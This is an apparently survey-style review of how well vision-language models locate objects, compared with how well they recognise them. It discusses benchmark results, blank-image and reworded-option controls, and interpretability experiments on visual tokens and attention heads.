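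To see whether these boxes were wrong, Yen checked a random sample by eye. He judged that 151 of 200 boxes with no overlap, and 88 of 96 that overlapped a different class, enclosed a real object that matched the name. Extrapolating to all the failures, he estimated that 73% were valid detections, or 63% excluding regions such as sky and wall. Knowing the names could have influenced his judgement, so two other people looked at 100 boxes without seeing the names. Their judgements gave valid shares of 77% and 66%, and Yen gives a range of about two thirds to just over three quarters.

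The estimate has weaknesses. The audit without names was small, and Yen replaced one of its annotators after seeing their results, because they had counted sky and walls as objects against the instructions. A program identified the loose boxes by matching names and may have missed some. But a comparison with LVIS, a dataset that labels many more categories in the same images, does not depend on these judgements. It confirmed that at least 39.6% of the failures it could check were real objects.

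The low box score is only partly due to unlabelled objects. The system also found just 38.7% of the objects that COCO does label. It may have missed some of these because the detector searches only for objects that the language model lists. Yen did not measure how much each cause lowers the score.

These percentages apply to a system that uses a separate detector to draw boxes, and they may not hold for a model that writes its own. The problem is greatest when a model chooses which objects to name and its answers are scored against a fixed list. A location-only question largely avoids this, because the examiner asks only about labeled objects.

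### Splitting a failed question

Researchers can also take a question that a model failed and ask its parts separately. Jiang and colleagues did this in 2024 with MiniGPT-v2, LLaVA-1.5 and Shikra, three open models with about 7 billion parameters each. They first prompted the models to detect, for example, "the camouflaged objects". To answer correctly, a model had to interpret "camouflaged", identify which object fitted that description and draw a box around it.

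When a model failed to locate an object of a given type, the researchers split the request, asking which object was of that type and, separately, asking the model to locate an object they named. The models could often do both, especially with transparent objects and objects that stand out from the background. In the medical images, the models drew better boxes when the prompt asked for "flat bumps or tiny mushroom-like stalks". One of them, MiniGPT-v2, had described a picture of a colon as the inside of an orange, so a model can draw a usable box without correctly naming the scene.

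This part of the study consists of a few illustrated examples, and their selection favours the split questions. A model that sometimes fails by chance will do better when it retries the questions it failed, whatever the wording. A fair comparison would also repeat the original question and split the questions that the model had answered correctly. The three models are old now, so the examples are mainly useful as an early demonstration of the method.

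Mundra and colleagues split the task differently, by showing the model where the object is. Other questions about their crowded scenes ask for an attribute of one object among, on average, about 48 others of the same category. These questions typically identify the object with a description such as "the plant whose pot is vertically striped with yellow and white". When the researchers marked the object in the picture instead of describing it, accuracy rose by about 15.5 points on average. The gain measures how much accuracy the models had lost by having to both understand the description and find the object. The remaining errors must have other causes, such as misreading the attribute.

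### Precise boxes and rough positions

The opposite comparison keeps the object's name fixed and varies how precisely the model must locate it. Mirjalili, Giahi and colleagues (2025), in *Spatial Reasoning in Foundation Models*, placed computer-generated furniture in about 11,000 artificial scenes, so they knew each item's exact box. They named the item and asked for its box, its cell in a two-by-two or three-by-three grid, and its position in the front or back of the scene. They also ran specialised vision models and converted the boxes these produced into grid cells. The table shows the best specialised model, GroundingDINO, and five of the seven vision-language models.

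| Model | Average IoU of boxes | Four cells (%) | Nine cells (%) | Front or back (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GroundingDINO | 0.77 | 81.6 | 79.9 | Not tested |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.55 | 64.3 | 56.5 | 87.4 |
| LLaVA-Next | 0.55 | 55.1 | 42.9 | 63.4 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 0.39 | 64.5 | 54.8 | 83.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.21 | 26.2 | 24.1 | 67.7 |
| GPT-4o | 0.18 | 25.2 | 31.5 | 45.5 |

LLaVA-Next drew much better boxes than LLaVA-OneVision but chose the right quarter of the picture less often. Ranking the two models by box score alone would put them in the wrong order for anyone who only needed the quarter.

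Mirjalili and colleagues conclude that detectors draw precise boxes but have limited ability to reason about layout, while vision-language models pick up coarse layout. Their results support only part of this. The specialised models did better on both grids and did not take the front-or-back test, so the results don't show that they are worse at layout. The vision-language models' front-or-back scores are also less impressive than they look, because the published precision and recall figures imply that about 78% of the images had the same correct answer. A model that always gave that answer would have beaten Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and LLaVA-Next.

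Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o did no better than guessing on the four cells. The box prompt asked for pixel coordinates, which may have lowered their box scores, but this would not explain the grid results, because the grid options were in plain English. In Frontera Del Valle's test, a later version of Gemini did far better at choosing among nine regions. The newer model may be better, or his photographs may have been easier, because they left out objects near cell borders. But even a model that locates objects poorly should beat guessing among four cells, so a fault in how the test sent the images or read the replies is also possible.

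## Location categories in broad benchmarks

Asking both what an object is and where it is requires a purpose-built test. General test suites cover many abilities, each with a separate set of questions. Their builders label each question with a skill and compare a model's average scores across skills. If a model scores 97% on recognition and 65% on position, for example, they report position as a weakness.

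### Thirty photographs per skill

*MME* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2023), an early suite of this kind, tested 30 models on 14 skills. Four of the skills concern common objects: their presence, number, position and colour. Each of these four has 30 COCO photographs, with two yes-or-no questions per photograph, one correctly answered "yes" and the other "no". In this format, the invented kitchen photograph might come with the questions "Is the microwave on the right?" and "Is the microwave on the left?"

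The score for a skill is the percentage of questions answered correctly plus the percentage of photographs for which both answers are correct, so the maximum is 200. Random guessing scores about 75, and always answering "yes" scores 50.

| Model | Existence | Count | Position | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPHINX | 195 | 160 | 153 | 160 |
| Lion | 190 | 155 | 153 | 180 |
| LLaVA | 185 | 155 | 133 | 170 |
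| GPT-4V | 190 | 160 | 95 | 150 |
| Otter | 195 | 88 | 87 | 113 |
| InstructBLIP | 185 | 143 | 67 | 153 |

Fu and colleagues conclude that the models are not sensitive enough to position. Their comparison is fairer than most, because the tests of the four skills use the same format, chance level and number of photographs. Position was the lowest of the four scores for 27 of the 30 models and tied for lowest for two more. However, all the models answered the same 60 position questions. If those questions were about small or partly hidden objects, every model would have done worse on them.

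GPT-4V answered 65% of the position questions correctly, but got both questions right for only 30% of the photographs. It therefore got exactly one right for each of the other photographs, since 30 + 70/2 = 65. Mistaking left for right would have produced two wrong answers for a photograph, but this never happened. Instead, GPT-4V seems to have given the same answer to both questions for 21 of the 30 photographs. A general preference for "yes" or "no" can't fully explain this, because it got both existence questions right for 93% of the photographs. More likely, it often couldn't determine the position and defaulted to one answer.

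With only 30 photographs, the size of the gap is uncertain. GPT-4V got both position questions right for 9 of them, which gives a 95% interval of about 17% to 48%. For existence, the interval is about 79% to 98%. These intervals don't overlap, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

Researchers still use MME, but they don't always report scores for each category. *Test-Time Latent Computation to Improve Visual Perception in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) gives only the overall score. Position accounts for 200 of the 2,800 points, so a model could improve its total considerably without getting better at position.

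### Larger suites from 2023

*SEED-Bench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) has 19,242 multiple-choice questions, of which 4,649 are about location. In a sample recognition question, the model chooses whether the visible animal is a horse, a cow, a sheep or a goat. In a sample location question, it chooses whether the dog in the living room is on the fireplace, the table, the chair or the rug.

To make these questions, the researchers ran programs that found the objects in each picture and drew boxes around them. They gave the object labels and box coordinates to ChatGPT as text and asked it to write questions with four options. Human annotators then chose the correct answers and discarded questions that had no correct option or more than one.

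Under the instructions given to ChatGPT, a location question should not require looking at other objects. The dog question breaks this rule, because a model has to recognise the rug to know that the dog is on it. A model could also guess the answer, since dogs lie on rugs more often than on fireplaces. Li and colleagues removed the 5.5% of questions that three language models all answered correctly without the picture, but a question stayed in if at least one of the three got it wrong.

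The best location score was 43.6%, and LLaVA scored 28.4%, compared with 25% for guessing. The highest average across all nine skills tested on still images, including location, was 58.8%. Location was therefore one of the harder skills, but spatial relations were no easier, since the best model in that category, InstructBLIP, got only about 40% of the questions right.

Some later comparisons make the gap harder to see. *SEED-Bench-2* (2023) has 24,000 questions on 27 skills, and its main chart ranks the models on each skill. A model can rank first on location with a score close to chance, so ranks can't show whether location is harder than recognition.

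*MMBench* (2023) covers 20 abilities, but its main results combine them into six broad groups, none of which covers only location. To find the hardest abilities, the researchers looked at the best score any model achieved on each. Identifying relations between objects was among the hardest, along with judging image quality and reading diagrams. Their list of common weaknesses does not mention locating a single object. Using the best score prevents a few poor models from making an ability look hard, but faulty questions still can, because they lower every model's score.

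MMBench counts a question as correct only if the model answers it correctly under every rotation of the options, which reduced GPT-4V's score on one part of the test from 85.1% to 74.3%. This rule can also widen gaps between categories. Suppose a model chooses correctly 95% of the time on recognition questions and 85% of the time on location questions, with errors that are independent across rotations. With four options, it would be right in all four rotations for 81% of the recognition questions and 52% of the location questions, widening the gap from 10 points to 29.

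According to the survey *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro later reached about 85% on MMBench overall, while many open models still had difficulty with precise spatial relationships.

### Position alone, then with counting

Zhang, Ng and colleagues (2024), in *SPHERE*, tested position, counting, distance and size separately before combining them. They wrote 2,285 questions by hand about COCO photographs. Position means a relation, such as whether a girl is to the left or right of a man. The researchers assume, without testing, that models can recognise the objects, so there is no recognition score for comparison. The closest control is the set of size questions, in which the model picks the larger of two objects at about the same distance from the camera. Position and size questions both offer two options.

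GPT-4o scored 71.7% on position and 89.4% on size, or 0.43 and 0.79 after correction for chance. People scored 90.4% and 95.0%, or 0.81 and 0.90. People also found the position questions harder than the size questions, but by a much smaller margin.

The position score also mixes two kinds of question. Of the 357 items, 185 use the camera's viewpoint, and 172 use the viewpoint of a person, animal or vehicle in the picture.

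| Model | Position, all (%) | Camera's viewpoint (%) | Viewpoint within the picture (%) | Size (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.7 | 79.5 | 63.4 | 89.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 68.6 | 83.2 | 52.9 | 86.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 63.7 | 78.7 | 47.6 | 89.3 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 61.8 | 77.9 | 44.5 | 76.0 |

Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 18 points lower on position than on size, but only 4 points lower when the position questions used the camera's viewpoint. Phi-3.5-Vision had no gap on those questions. Most of the apparent weakness of these two models comes from questions that require them to imagine another viewpoint. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL-72B still had a gap of about 10 points with the camera's viewpoint, so perspective does not fully explain their weakness.

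The combined questions ask how many objects of a certain kind stand in a given relation to something else. People answered 95.6% of them correctly and GPT-4o 54.4%. A model's separate scores on counting and position do not predict its combined score well. If the combined questions required both skills and errors in each were independent, the combined score would be roughly the product of the two separate scores. That product is close to the actual score for GPT-4o (55%), but too high for Qwen2-VL-72B (51%, against an actual 37.3%) and too low for LLaVA-OneVision-7B (46%, against an actual 53.3%). The product is only a rough estimate, because the answer to a two-option position question is much easier to guess than a number.

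### Skill scores from mixed questions

*SpaCE-10* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists ten basic skills, including object recognition and spatial location, but never tests any of them alone. Its questions, about 5,000 on indoor scenes, fall into eight types, each combining several skills. The score for a skill is the average accuracy over all the question types that involve it.

This method can't separate recognition from location. All eight question types involve recognition, and seven of them involve location. The exception asks how many functional areas a scene has, such as a workspace or a dining area. If L is a model's location score and q its score on this one type, its recognition score is

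R = (7L + q) / 8,

so L − R = (L − q) / 8. The difference between the two skill scores depends entirely on whether the model is better or worse at counting functional areas than at the other seven types.

Based on the published results by question type, GPT-4o scores higher for location (49.5%) than for recognition (47.4%) because it did poorly at counting areas. InternVL2.5-1B, a very small model, did well at counting areas and scores 31.0% for location and 33.9% for recognition, so neither difference is evidence of which skill is stronger.

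The skill labels are also doubtful. One question type asks which option contains no object from the scene, and another asks how many beds there are. Both are labelled as involving location, although a model could answer them by recognising the objects without working out where they are. Gong and colleagues identify counting, not location, as the main weakness.

A better way to isolate a skill is to compare two versions of a question that differ only in whether they require it. Gong and colleagues do something similar for the skill of combining several views of a room. When they rewrote size questions to require this skill, the average accuracy of four models fell from 57.3% to 38.2%. The drop may have other causes, since the new questions also involve more objects. There is no such comparison for location, because the simpler questions also require locating objects.

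### Street scenes

*ERGeoBench* (Xue, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,207 street panoramas from around the world. It mainly tests whether a model can work out where on Earth a picture was taken, but also has separate questions about recognition and layout. The recognition questions cover buildings, signs, plants, terrain and infrastructure. "Yaw" is the horizontal direction in which something lies, measured as an angle.

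| Model | Recognition (%) | Left or right (%) | Two-dimensional position (%) | Yaw (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.8 | 64.9 | 24.9 | 31.2 |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 81.1 | 77.7 | 21.8 | 33.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.3 | 69.5 | 19.6 | 14.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 69.1 | 79.4 | 29.7 | 39.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66.4 | 59.7 | 17.9 | 12.8 |
| InternVL3-8B | 76.0 | 66.7 | 9.8 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 70.2 | 77.5 | 19.7 | 40.3 |
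| InternVL2.5-8B | 69.5 | 67.3 | 3.5 | 28.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 61.5 | 72.6 | 9.2 | 24.2 |

Three of the five proprietary models (the first five in the table) scored above 70% on recognition. Six of the nine models scored below 20% on two-dimensional position, but only two scored that low on yaw. Xue and colleagues describe recognition as largely solved for clear street views and spatial awareness as the bottleneck.

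The difference in question format makes the gap look larger, though. The recognition questions are multiple-choice or true-or-false, so guessing earns a substantial score. For the spatial questions, models write short answers, and another model judges whether they match the key. InternVL2.5-8B scored 67.3% on left and right but only 3.5% on two-dimensional position, so the required form of the answer may have lowered its score substantially. Oddly, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored higher than the newer Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on all three spatial measures in the table, which could also be an effect of the answer format or the judging.

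GPT-4o had helped to prepare the questions, so the researchers also tested two other OpenAI models, GPT-5 and o1, to check whether GPT-4o had an advantage. GPT-5 averaged 89.8% on recognition and 64.9% across all seven spatial skills, a gap of 25 points, compared with 39 points for GPT-4o. The gap for o1 was only 13 points, but this was partly because its recognition score was lower, at 68.4%, so a smaller gap does not always mean that a model is better at locating things.

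### When a category gap is convincing

A model's scores in two categories can differ widely just because the pictures differ. Suppose a model correctly named 40% of small objects and 81% of medium-sized ones, and located them at the same rates. These are the rates at which OFA-Large drew acceptable boxes. If a tenth of the objects in the recognition category and half of those in the location category were small, and the rest were medium-sized, the model would score 77% on recognition and 61% on location.

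Wrong labels in the answer key can add to the gap between recognition and location scores. If 2% of the recognition answers and 10% of the location answers in the key were wrong, a perfect model would score 98% on recognition and 90% on location. Location keys probably contain more errors, because some positions are borderline and the viewpoint is sometimes unclear.

Chance correction accounts for differences in the number of options, but not for these problems. Asking both questions about the same objects removes differences between pictures. Human scores for each category, which SPHERE provides, help show whether one set of questions is harder or more ambiguous.

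The evidence that models are weak at locating objects is also stronger if many models do worse on location than on recognition, especially across test suites whose questions were written independently and so are unlikely to share the same flaws. So far, the results agree only in part. Position was clearly the weakest of the four object skills in MME, but in SPHERE, GPT-4o did about as badly on distance as on position.

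### Results from late 2026

Newer models do very well on some spatial tests and poorly on others. *Spatial Memory Agent* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, August 2026) reports scores for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a large open model, on five spatial benchmarks. Without the paper's memory system, the model scored 87.3% on EmbSpatial, which tests simple relations such as above, left and close, but only 40.0% on Omni3D, which tests relations in three dimensions. Its average over the five was 65.3%, which depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. None of the five provides a recognition score for comparison.

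Scores on broader spatial tasks are rising quickly. In Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, models draw floor plans of 50 apartments from about 20 photographs of each. A score of 0 matches random performance and 1 is perfect. When the test came out in May 2026, the best model, GPT-5.5, scored 0.362. By late October, Gemini 4 Carbon had reached 0.586, equal to the human score, which covers only 12 of the apartments.

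This result is weak evidence of how well models judge position in an image. Half of the score depends on which rooms connect to which, and the scoring ignores rotation and reflection, so a model that swapped left and right throughout a floor plan would lose no points.

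## Whether the model looked: blank images, reworded questions and guesses

A model can answer a location question correctly without using the picture, for example by guessing that a lamp is above a table because lamps usually are. This makes its location score too high. The score can also be too low, because a model may find both objects and still answer wrongly due to the words it has to choose from. Each problem needs its own control.

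### A grey image in place of the photograph

Researchers can test whether a model's answers come from the picture by replacing it with a plain grey image of the same size, asking the same question and checking whether accuracy falls. Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Decodable Is Not Grounded* with ViewSpatial-Bench, a set of questions about where one object is relative to another from the camera's viewpoint. They grouped 1,047 questions by direction and had models choose between two opposites, such as "above" and "below".

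The table shows Qwen2.5-VL-7B's balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracies for the two possible correct answers. A model that always gives the same answer scores 50%.

| Question | Number | Real picture (%) | Grey image (%) | Wrong picture (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right | 518 | 82.6 | 50.7 | 50.7 |
| Above or below | 376 | 69.8 | 70.3 | 68.6 |
| Front or back | 153 | 31.6 | 46.3 | 45.7 |

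The model's left-or-right answers depended on the picture, since accuracy fell to chance without it. Its above-or-below answers were as accurate with a grey image, so they seem to follow a prior. Its front-or-back answers depended on the picture but came out reversed, since accuracy was below chance with the picture and about chance without it.

With a grey image, the model got about 99% of the "above" questions right but only 40% of the "below" questions, which Liao and colleagues describe as a default to "above". Its balanced accuracy was 70%, whereas always answering "above" would have given 50%. The model answered "above" more often when that was correct, so the question itself must have helped, most likely through the names of the objects.

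### Fourteen models

Liao and colleagues tested 14 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters and report the same three outcomes in all the "capable" ones. The table gives balanced accuracy for seven of them when they were shown the real picture.

| Model | Left or right (%) | Above or below (%) | Front or back (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 87.7 | 94.6 | 22.4 |
| InternVL3-14B | 88.0 | 90.0 | 28.2 |
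| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 82.6 | 69.8 | 31.6 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 75.3 | 66.6 | 37.8 |
| Pixtral-12B | 70.8 | 74.5 | 42.2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 69.8 | 78.4 | 45.6 |
| SmolVLM-2.2B | 47.4 | 57.4 | 47.8 |

Not every model fits this pattern. SmolVLM-2.2B, Gemma-3-4B and SpaceQwen-3B scored at about chance even on left and right. With only 153 front-or-back questions, a model that guessed would usually score between 42% and 58%, and only six of the 14 models scored below that range. In the InternVL3 family, however, the reversal does grow with model size, as accuracy falls from 38.1% for the 2B version to 28.2% for the 14B version.

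The reversal also depends on the test, since Qwen2.5-VL-7B got 99.5% of the front-or-behind questions right on What'sUp. Liao and colleagues suspect that the reversal comes from a conflict between conventions, because "in front" from the camera's viewpoint can mean nearer to the camera or further ahead of it. When they reworded the options as "closer" and "farther", accuracy was still only 32.7%. The model's answers may still have been correct, because accuracy would also be low if the answer key used the other convention and they translated its labels directly.

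The model can use a photograph to judge vertical position, at least in some cases. On What'sUp, where the objects' names don't reveal the answer, it got 99.5% of the on-or-under questions right when shown the correct photograph and 47.6% when shown a wrong one.

### Why a probe and steering suggested otherwise

Without the grey image, the same experiments would have supported the opposite conclusion about "above" and "below". Liao and colleagues trained a linear probe on the model's vectors at the point where it answers. The probe identified the correct vertical answer 94.1% of the time, compared with 84.9% for left and right. They then steered the model, changing its behaviour by altering its vectors. Strengthening the vertical signal raised accuracy on above/below questions from 59% to 79% and left accuracy on left/right questions almost unchanged.

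The same steering raised accuracy by 21 points with the real picture and by 19 points with a grey image. The gain is therefore weak evidence that the model had already encoded the vertical positions and only needed steering to use them.

Neither the probe nor the steering required information from the picture. The vectors at that point also carry information from the question, so a probe can learn which named objects tend to be above others. Steering could raise the score by making the model say "below" more often, since "below" was correct for 69% of the questions and the model got most of those wrong.

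### Questions that need no picture

Test builders can also leave out the picture. Liu and colleagues did this in 2025 for SpatialMQA, their test of spatial relations that excludes questions answerable from general knowledge. A text-only model scored 24.4%, compared with 27.2% for random choice and 98.4% for people, so the exclusion seems to have worked.

Many general tests depend less on the image. *MMGist* (2026) reports text-only accuracy of 66.7% on AI2D, a test about diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, a test of expert knowledge. It attributes this to wording that leaves only one plausible answer and to facts the language model learned in training.

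A test can also contain patterns that a model learns only through training. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set" to Expose Exploitable Non-Visual Shortcuts* (2025) describes a check that trains a text-only model on some of a test's questions and scores it on the rest. The training raised the model's score by 17.9 points on VSI-Bench and 13.1 points on CV-Bench, two spatial tests that build questions from templates. Revising VSI-Bench to remove such patterns lowered a trained model's score without images from 44.7 to 32.0.

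Text-only scores need a correction for guessing. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) calculates how much of a model's advantage over chance remains without the image:

retention = (accuracy without image − chance) / (accuracy with image − chance).

Suppose a model scores 80% on a yes-or-no test with the images and 65% without them. It keeps only half of its advantage over guessing (15 of 30 points), even though it keeps 81% of its accuracy. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B on ViewSpatial-Bench, when a grey image replaces the picture, this retention is about 2% for left and right and slightly over 100% for above and below. The formula does not apply to front and back, because the model scored below chance there even with the picture.

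*Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) examined MMStar, a test whose builders had removed questions that language models could answer from the text alone. On 303 of its 1,500 questions, three models' combined accuracy was exactly the same with and without the image. That count can include questions the models got wrong both times, so it doesn't show that a fifth of the test can be answered without looking.

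### Checking each answer

Overall accuracy doesn't show which correct answers owe something to the picture. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Credit Audit for Multimodal Spatial Reasoning*, checked this answer by answer, using yes-or-no statements such as "the TV is above the cat". They measured the model's preference as

m = log p(yes) − log p(no),

with the photograph, with a grey image and with no image. They credited an answer to the picture only if the model favoured it more strongly with the photograph than in both other conditions.

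The table shows their results for GSR-COCO, a set of 880 statements about left, right, above and below.

| Model | Correct (%) | Correct and credited (%) | Correct but uncredited (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 90.9 | 78.2 | 12.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 81.9 | 55.7 | 26.3 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 71.5 | 55.3 | 16.1 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 58.4 | 34.4 | 24.0 |

On VSR, which tests more kinds of spatial relation, 16% to 21% of all answers were correct but uncredited. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the share was 10% to 11% for "left of" and "right of", 17% for "above" and 27% for "below", a pattern that resembles the vertical prior Liao and colleagues found. LLaVA-OneVision showed the opposite pattern, with 18% for "left of", 26% for "right of", and 10% to 11% for "above" and "below".

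A model can give an uncredited answer without guessing. Of Qwen3-VL-8B's 261 uncredited correct answers on VSR, about 253 were "no". A grey image contains neither a TV nor a cat, so "no" is a reasonable answer for a model that looks at it, and the model may give that answer more confidently than with the photograph. InternVL3.5-8B's uncredited answers look more like a general tendency to answer "yes". On GSR-COCO, nearly all of them were "yes", and the model answered "yes" to 784 of the 880 statements.

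The tendency to say "yes" also made InternVL3.5-8B's score understate how often the model took something relevant from the picture. It accepted the true statement and rejected the false one for only 19% of the 440 photographs. Yet for 62% of them, its preference for the true statement over the false one was stronger with the photograph than without it.

### When a grey image is not enough

A model that uses the picture may still do equally well with a grey image if the question gives away the answer. Liu, Qiu and colleagues tested this with drawings of two objects and a written note about their arrangement. When the note and the drawing agreed, the four models gave 1,510 correct answers, but 682 of these were not credited to the picture under the grey-image comparison. The researchers then reversed the arrangement in the drawing and left the note unchanged. In 91% of the 682 cases, the model's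 preference shifted towards the arrangement in the new drawing, and in 32% its answer changed.

A grey image therefore shows how much the picture adds to the text, while a reversed picture shows whether the model responds to the arrangement. This distinction matters for the vertical questions in ViewSpatial-Bench, on which Qwen3-VL-8B scored 94.6%. If it did as well with a grey image, nearly every answer must be guessable from the object names, and even a model that saw perfectly would gain almost nothing from the picture. The wrong-picture control does not establish whether the model used the picture either, because a wrong picture may not contain the named objects, leaving the model with only their names.

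Results from covering part of the picture are harder to interpret. *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Walter and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present, and on two broader tests. On POPE, Qwen3-VL-32B scored 96% normally, 81% with three quarters of the picture blacked out and 50% with an entirely black image. But "no" is the correct answer to about half of the questions. A model that answers "no" whenever it doesn't detect the object gets all of those right, so it could score 81% by detecting only about 62% of the objects that are present.

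These rates mainly measure recognition. POPE has no location questions, and in MME, another of the tests, only 60 of the roughly 2,370 questions are about position. The methods also need changes before they can test location. For example, Lan and colleagues blacked out the named object, but the black shape would show a model where the object was. Blurring has a similar problem, because a microwave on the right stays there when it is blurred.

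Models also rarely answer "unknown" when the image is blank. When Lan and colleagues offered that option with a black image, no model chose it more than 11% of the time. Different training can help. *Learning to Look* (2026) reports that a model wrongly answered "yes" without an image 31.2% of the time after standard training, and 0.8% of the time after training to detect missing images.

### Option words that attract the model

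A model that uses the picture can still be misled by the answer options. TableTest showed that rewording a task can change the score, and *Mechanistic Diagnostics of Spatial Lexical Bias* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traced one such effect to individual words. In one example, a model correctly chose between "left" and "right" in either order. When "behind" was added as a third option, the model chose it in all six orders.

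They tested nine open models on computer-generated scenes with two objects, and counted an answer as correct only if the model was right for every order of the options. They then selected 55 combinations of model, scene type and option words in which the model was perfect with two options but its accuracy fell by at least 80 points when a third spatial word appeared. These cases, which came from seven of the models, show how severe the effect can be, but not how common it is.

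Several controls suggest that the problem lies in how the language model handles the words:

- Adding a spatial word lowered accuracy by 97.8 points on average in these cases, while adding "quartz", "violin" or "lantern" lowered it by 16.7 points.
- The number of options was not the main cause. When the new spatial word replaced the old wrong option, so that there were still only two, accuracy fell from 100% to 16.3%.
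- The model's attention to the picture hardly changed. The attention maps with two and three options had an average correlation of 0.978.
- A probe could still identify the true relation in 99.8% of the wrong answers. With a blank image it was right only 13.7% of the time, so here the information did come from the picture.

The researchers then retrained only the language model, leaving the image encoder and the connector unchanged. The training examples showed a single pair of objects, a ring and a pyramid, and trained the model to prefer a correct answer over an incorrect one. In the selected cases, accuracy rose from 2.2% to 91.7% with three options and stayed at almost 100% with two. Instructions in the prompt raised accuracy to at most 10.7%.

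The retraining also helped on other tests with four options. The most any model gained was 68.0 points on What'sUp, 32.6 on SpatialMQA-Direct (a version of SpatialMQA) and 20.1 on VSR. Newer models gained less. On VSR, LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral rose from 9.4% to 29.5%, while Qwen3-VL-8B rose only from 38.1% to 42.6%.

The strict scoring makes these gains look larger than they would on an ordinary test, as it does with MMBench's rotated options. Four options have 24 possible orders, so if errors were independent, raising ordinary accuracy from 95% to 99% would raise the strict score from 29% to 79%.

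Retraining only the language model might also have taught it to read positions from the visual tokens better, so the success of this retraining does not by itself prove that the words were the problem. The comparison with irrelevant words is stronger evidence. But scores on VSR remain low, so other weaknesses are possible, including real failures to locate objects.

### Four models with the same score

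The invented models below all score 60% on a test where four answers (left, right, above and below) are equally common, so guessing would score 25%. The fourth column gives the score on the same pictures with simpler wording and fewer options, corrected and rescaled so that guessing would again score 25%. The last column gives the share of objects the model can name.

| Model | Original test (%) | Grey image (%) | Simpler wording (%) | Objects named (%) |
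|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 59 | 60 | 97 |
| B | 60 | 25 | 94 | 97 |
| C | 60 | 26 | 61 | 97 |
| D | 60 | 25 | 60 | 55 |

Model C is weak at locating objects. It uses the picture and recognises the objects, but it often gets their positions wrong even when the wording is simpler. Model B can locate the objects but has trouble with the original answer options. Model D often fails to recognise the objects, so its score is weak evidence about location. Model A could have got its score from the wording of the questions alone. Testing whether it can locate objects would require pictures that reverse the usual arrangement, such as a lamp under a table.

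## What experiments inside the network show

A model can use the picture, recognise the objects and still get their positions wrong. Researchers cannot tell from its answers alone where inside the network the error arises. With open models, whose weights anyone can download, they can also read the vectors at each layer, change them and see whether the answer changes. They have done this to study whether naming and locating objects rely on different parts of a model, and where the model loses an object's position.

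### Shuffling the visual tokens

In *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models*, Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig compared naming objects with locating them in two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 and in InternVL3.5-8B. They asked each model to list the objects in a COCO photograph and, separately, to draw a box around one of them. They then shuffled the visual tokens just before they entered the language model. Each token kept its contents, but its place in the sequence no longer matched its place in the picture.

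| Model | Locating, normal (%) | Locating, shuffled (%) | Naming, normal (%) | Naming, shuffled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 35.3 | 1.9 | 58.1 | 62.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 47.0 | 0.3 | 65.3 | 67.0 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 72.6 | 4.7 | 83.3 | 81.2 |

The models need the tokens to be in the right order when they draw a box, but not when they list what is in the picture. So the two tasks use different information, though the same layers of the network might still handle both the contents of the tokens and their order.

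Both tasks also depend on the tokens that cover the object. When the researchers replaced those tokens with an average token, LLaVA-7B's score fell to 5.9% for locating and 19.4% for naming. Replacing the same number of randomly chosen tokens left the scores at 35.1% and 56.6%.

### Enlarging an object

To make an object larger without changing the photograph, Schaumlöffel and colleagues next copied random tokens from inside the object over the tokens just outside it, in a ring one or two tokens wide. The copies were in the wrong places, so a piece of an eye might end up below the mouth. In LLaVA, each token covers a square 14 pixels wide, so a ring one token wide adds 14 pixels on each side.

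The models drew larger boxes. With one ring, the boxes best matched the true box enlarged by one token on each side, and with two rings, the true box enlarged by two. The researchers conclude that a model finds the region whose tokens belong to the object and draws a box around it, relying little on how the object's parts are arranged. They call this "containerization".

Shuffling only the tokens inside the object supports this for LLaVA. The 7B version's locating score stayed at 35.3%, and the 13B version's fell only from 47.0% to 45.2%. But InternVL3.5-8B's score fell by about half, from 72.6% to 37.7%, although the researchers describe the drop as slight. InternVL draws tighter boxes than LLaVA, so it may depend more on tokens that show where the object's edges are.

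### Which attention heads each task uses

Each layer of the language model has several attention heads that perform self-attention in parallel. Each head has its own learned weights, so different heads can move different information between tokens. LLaVA-7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, or 1,024 heads in all.

To find out which heads matter, the researchers used 50 photographs and a copy of each with the object erased. They ran the model on the original and saved the output of one head. Then they ran it on the erased copy and put the saved output in place of that head's own, a method known as patching. If this makes the correct answer more likely, the head was carrying information about the object. They measured the effect as

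MF = (P_erased − P_patched) / (P_erased − P_original),

where P is perplexity, which is lower when the model gives the correct answer a higher probability. If P is 9 for the erased copy, 3 for the original and 6 after patching, MF is 3/6 = 0.5, so that head alone restores half of what the model lost.

Almost all heads had values near zero. The exceptions were mostly in layers 11 to 16 in LLaVA and 16 to 22 in InternVL. In *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026) similarly traced the spatial features of another LLaVA model to a few heads in the middle layers.

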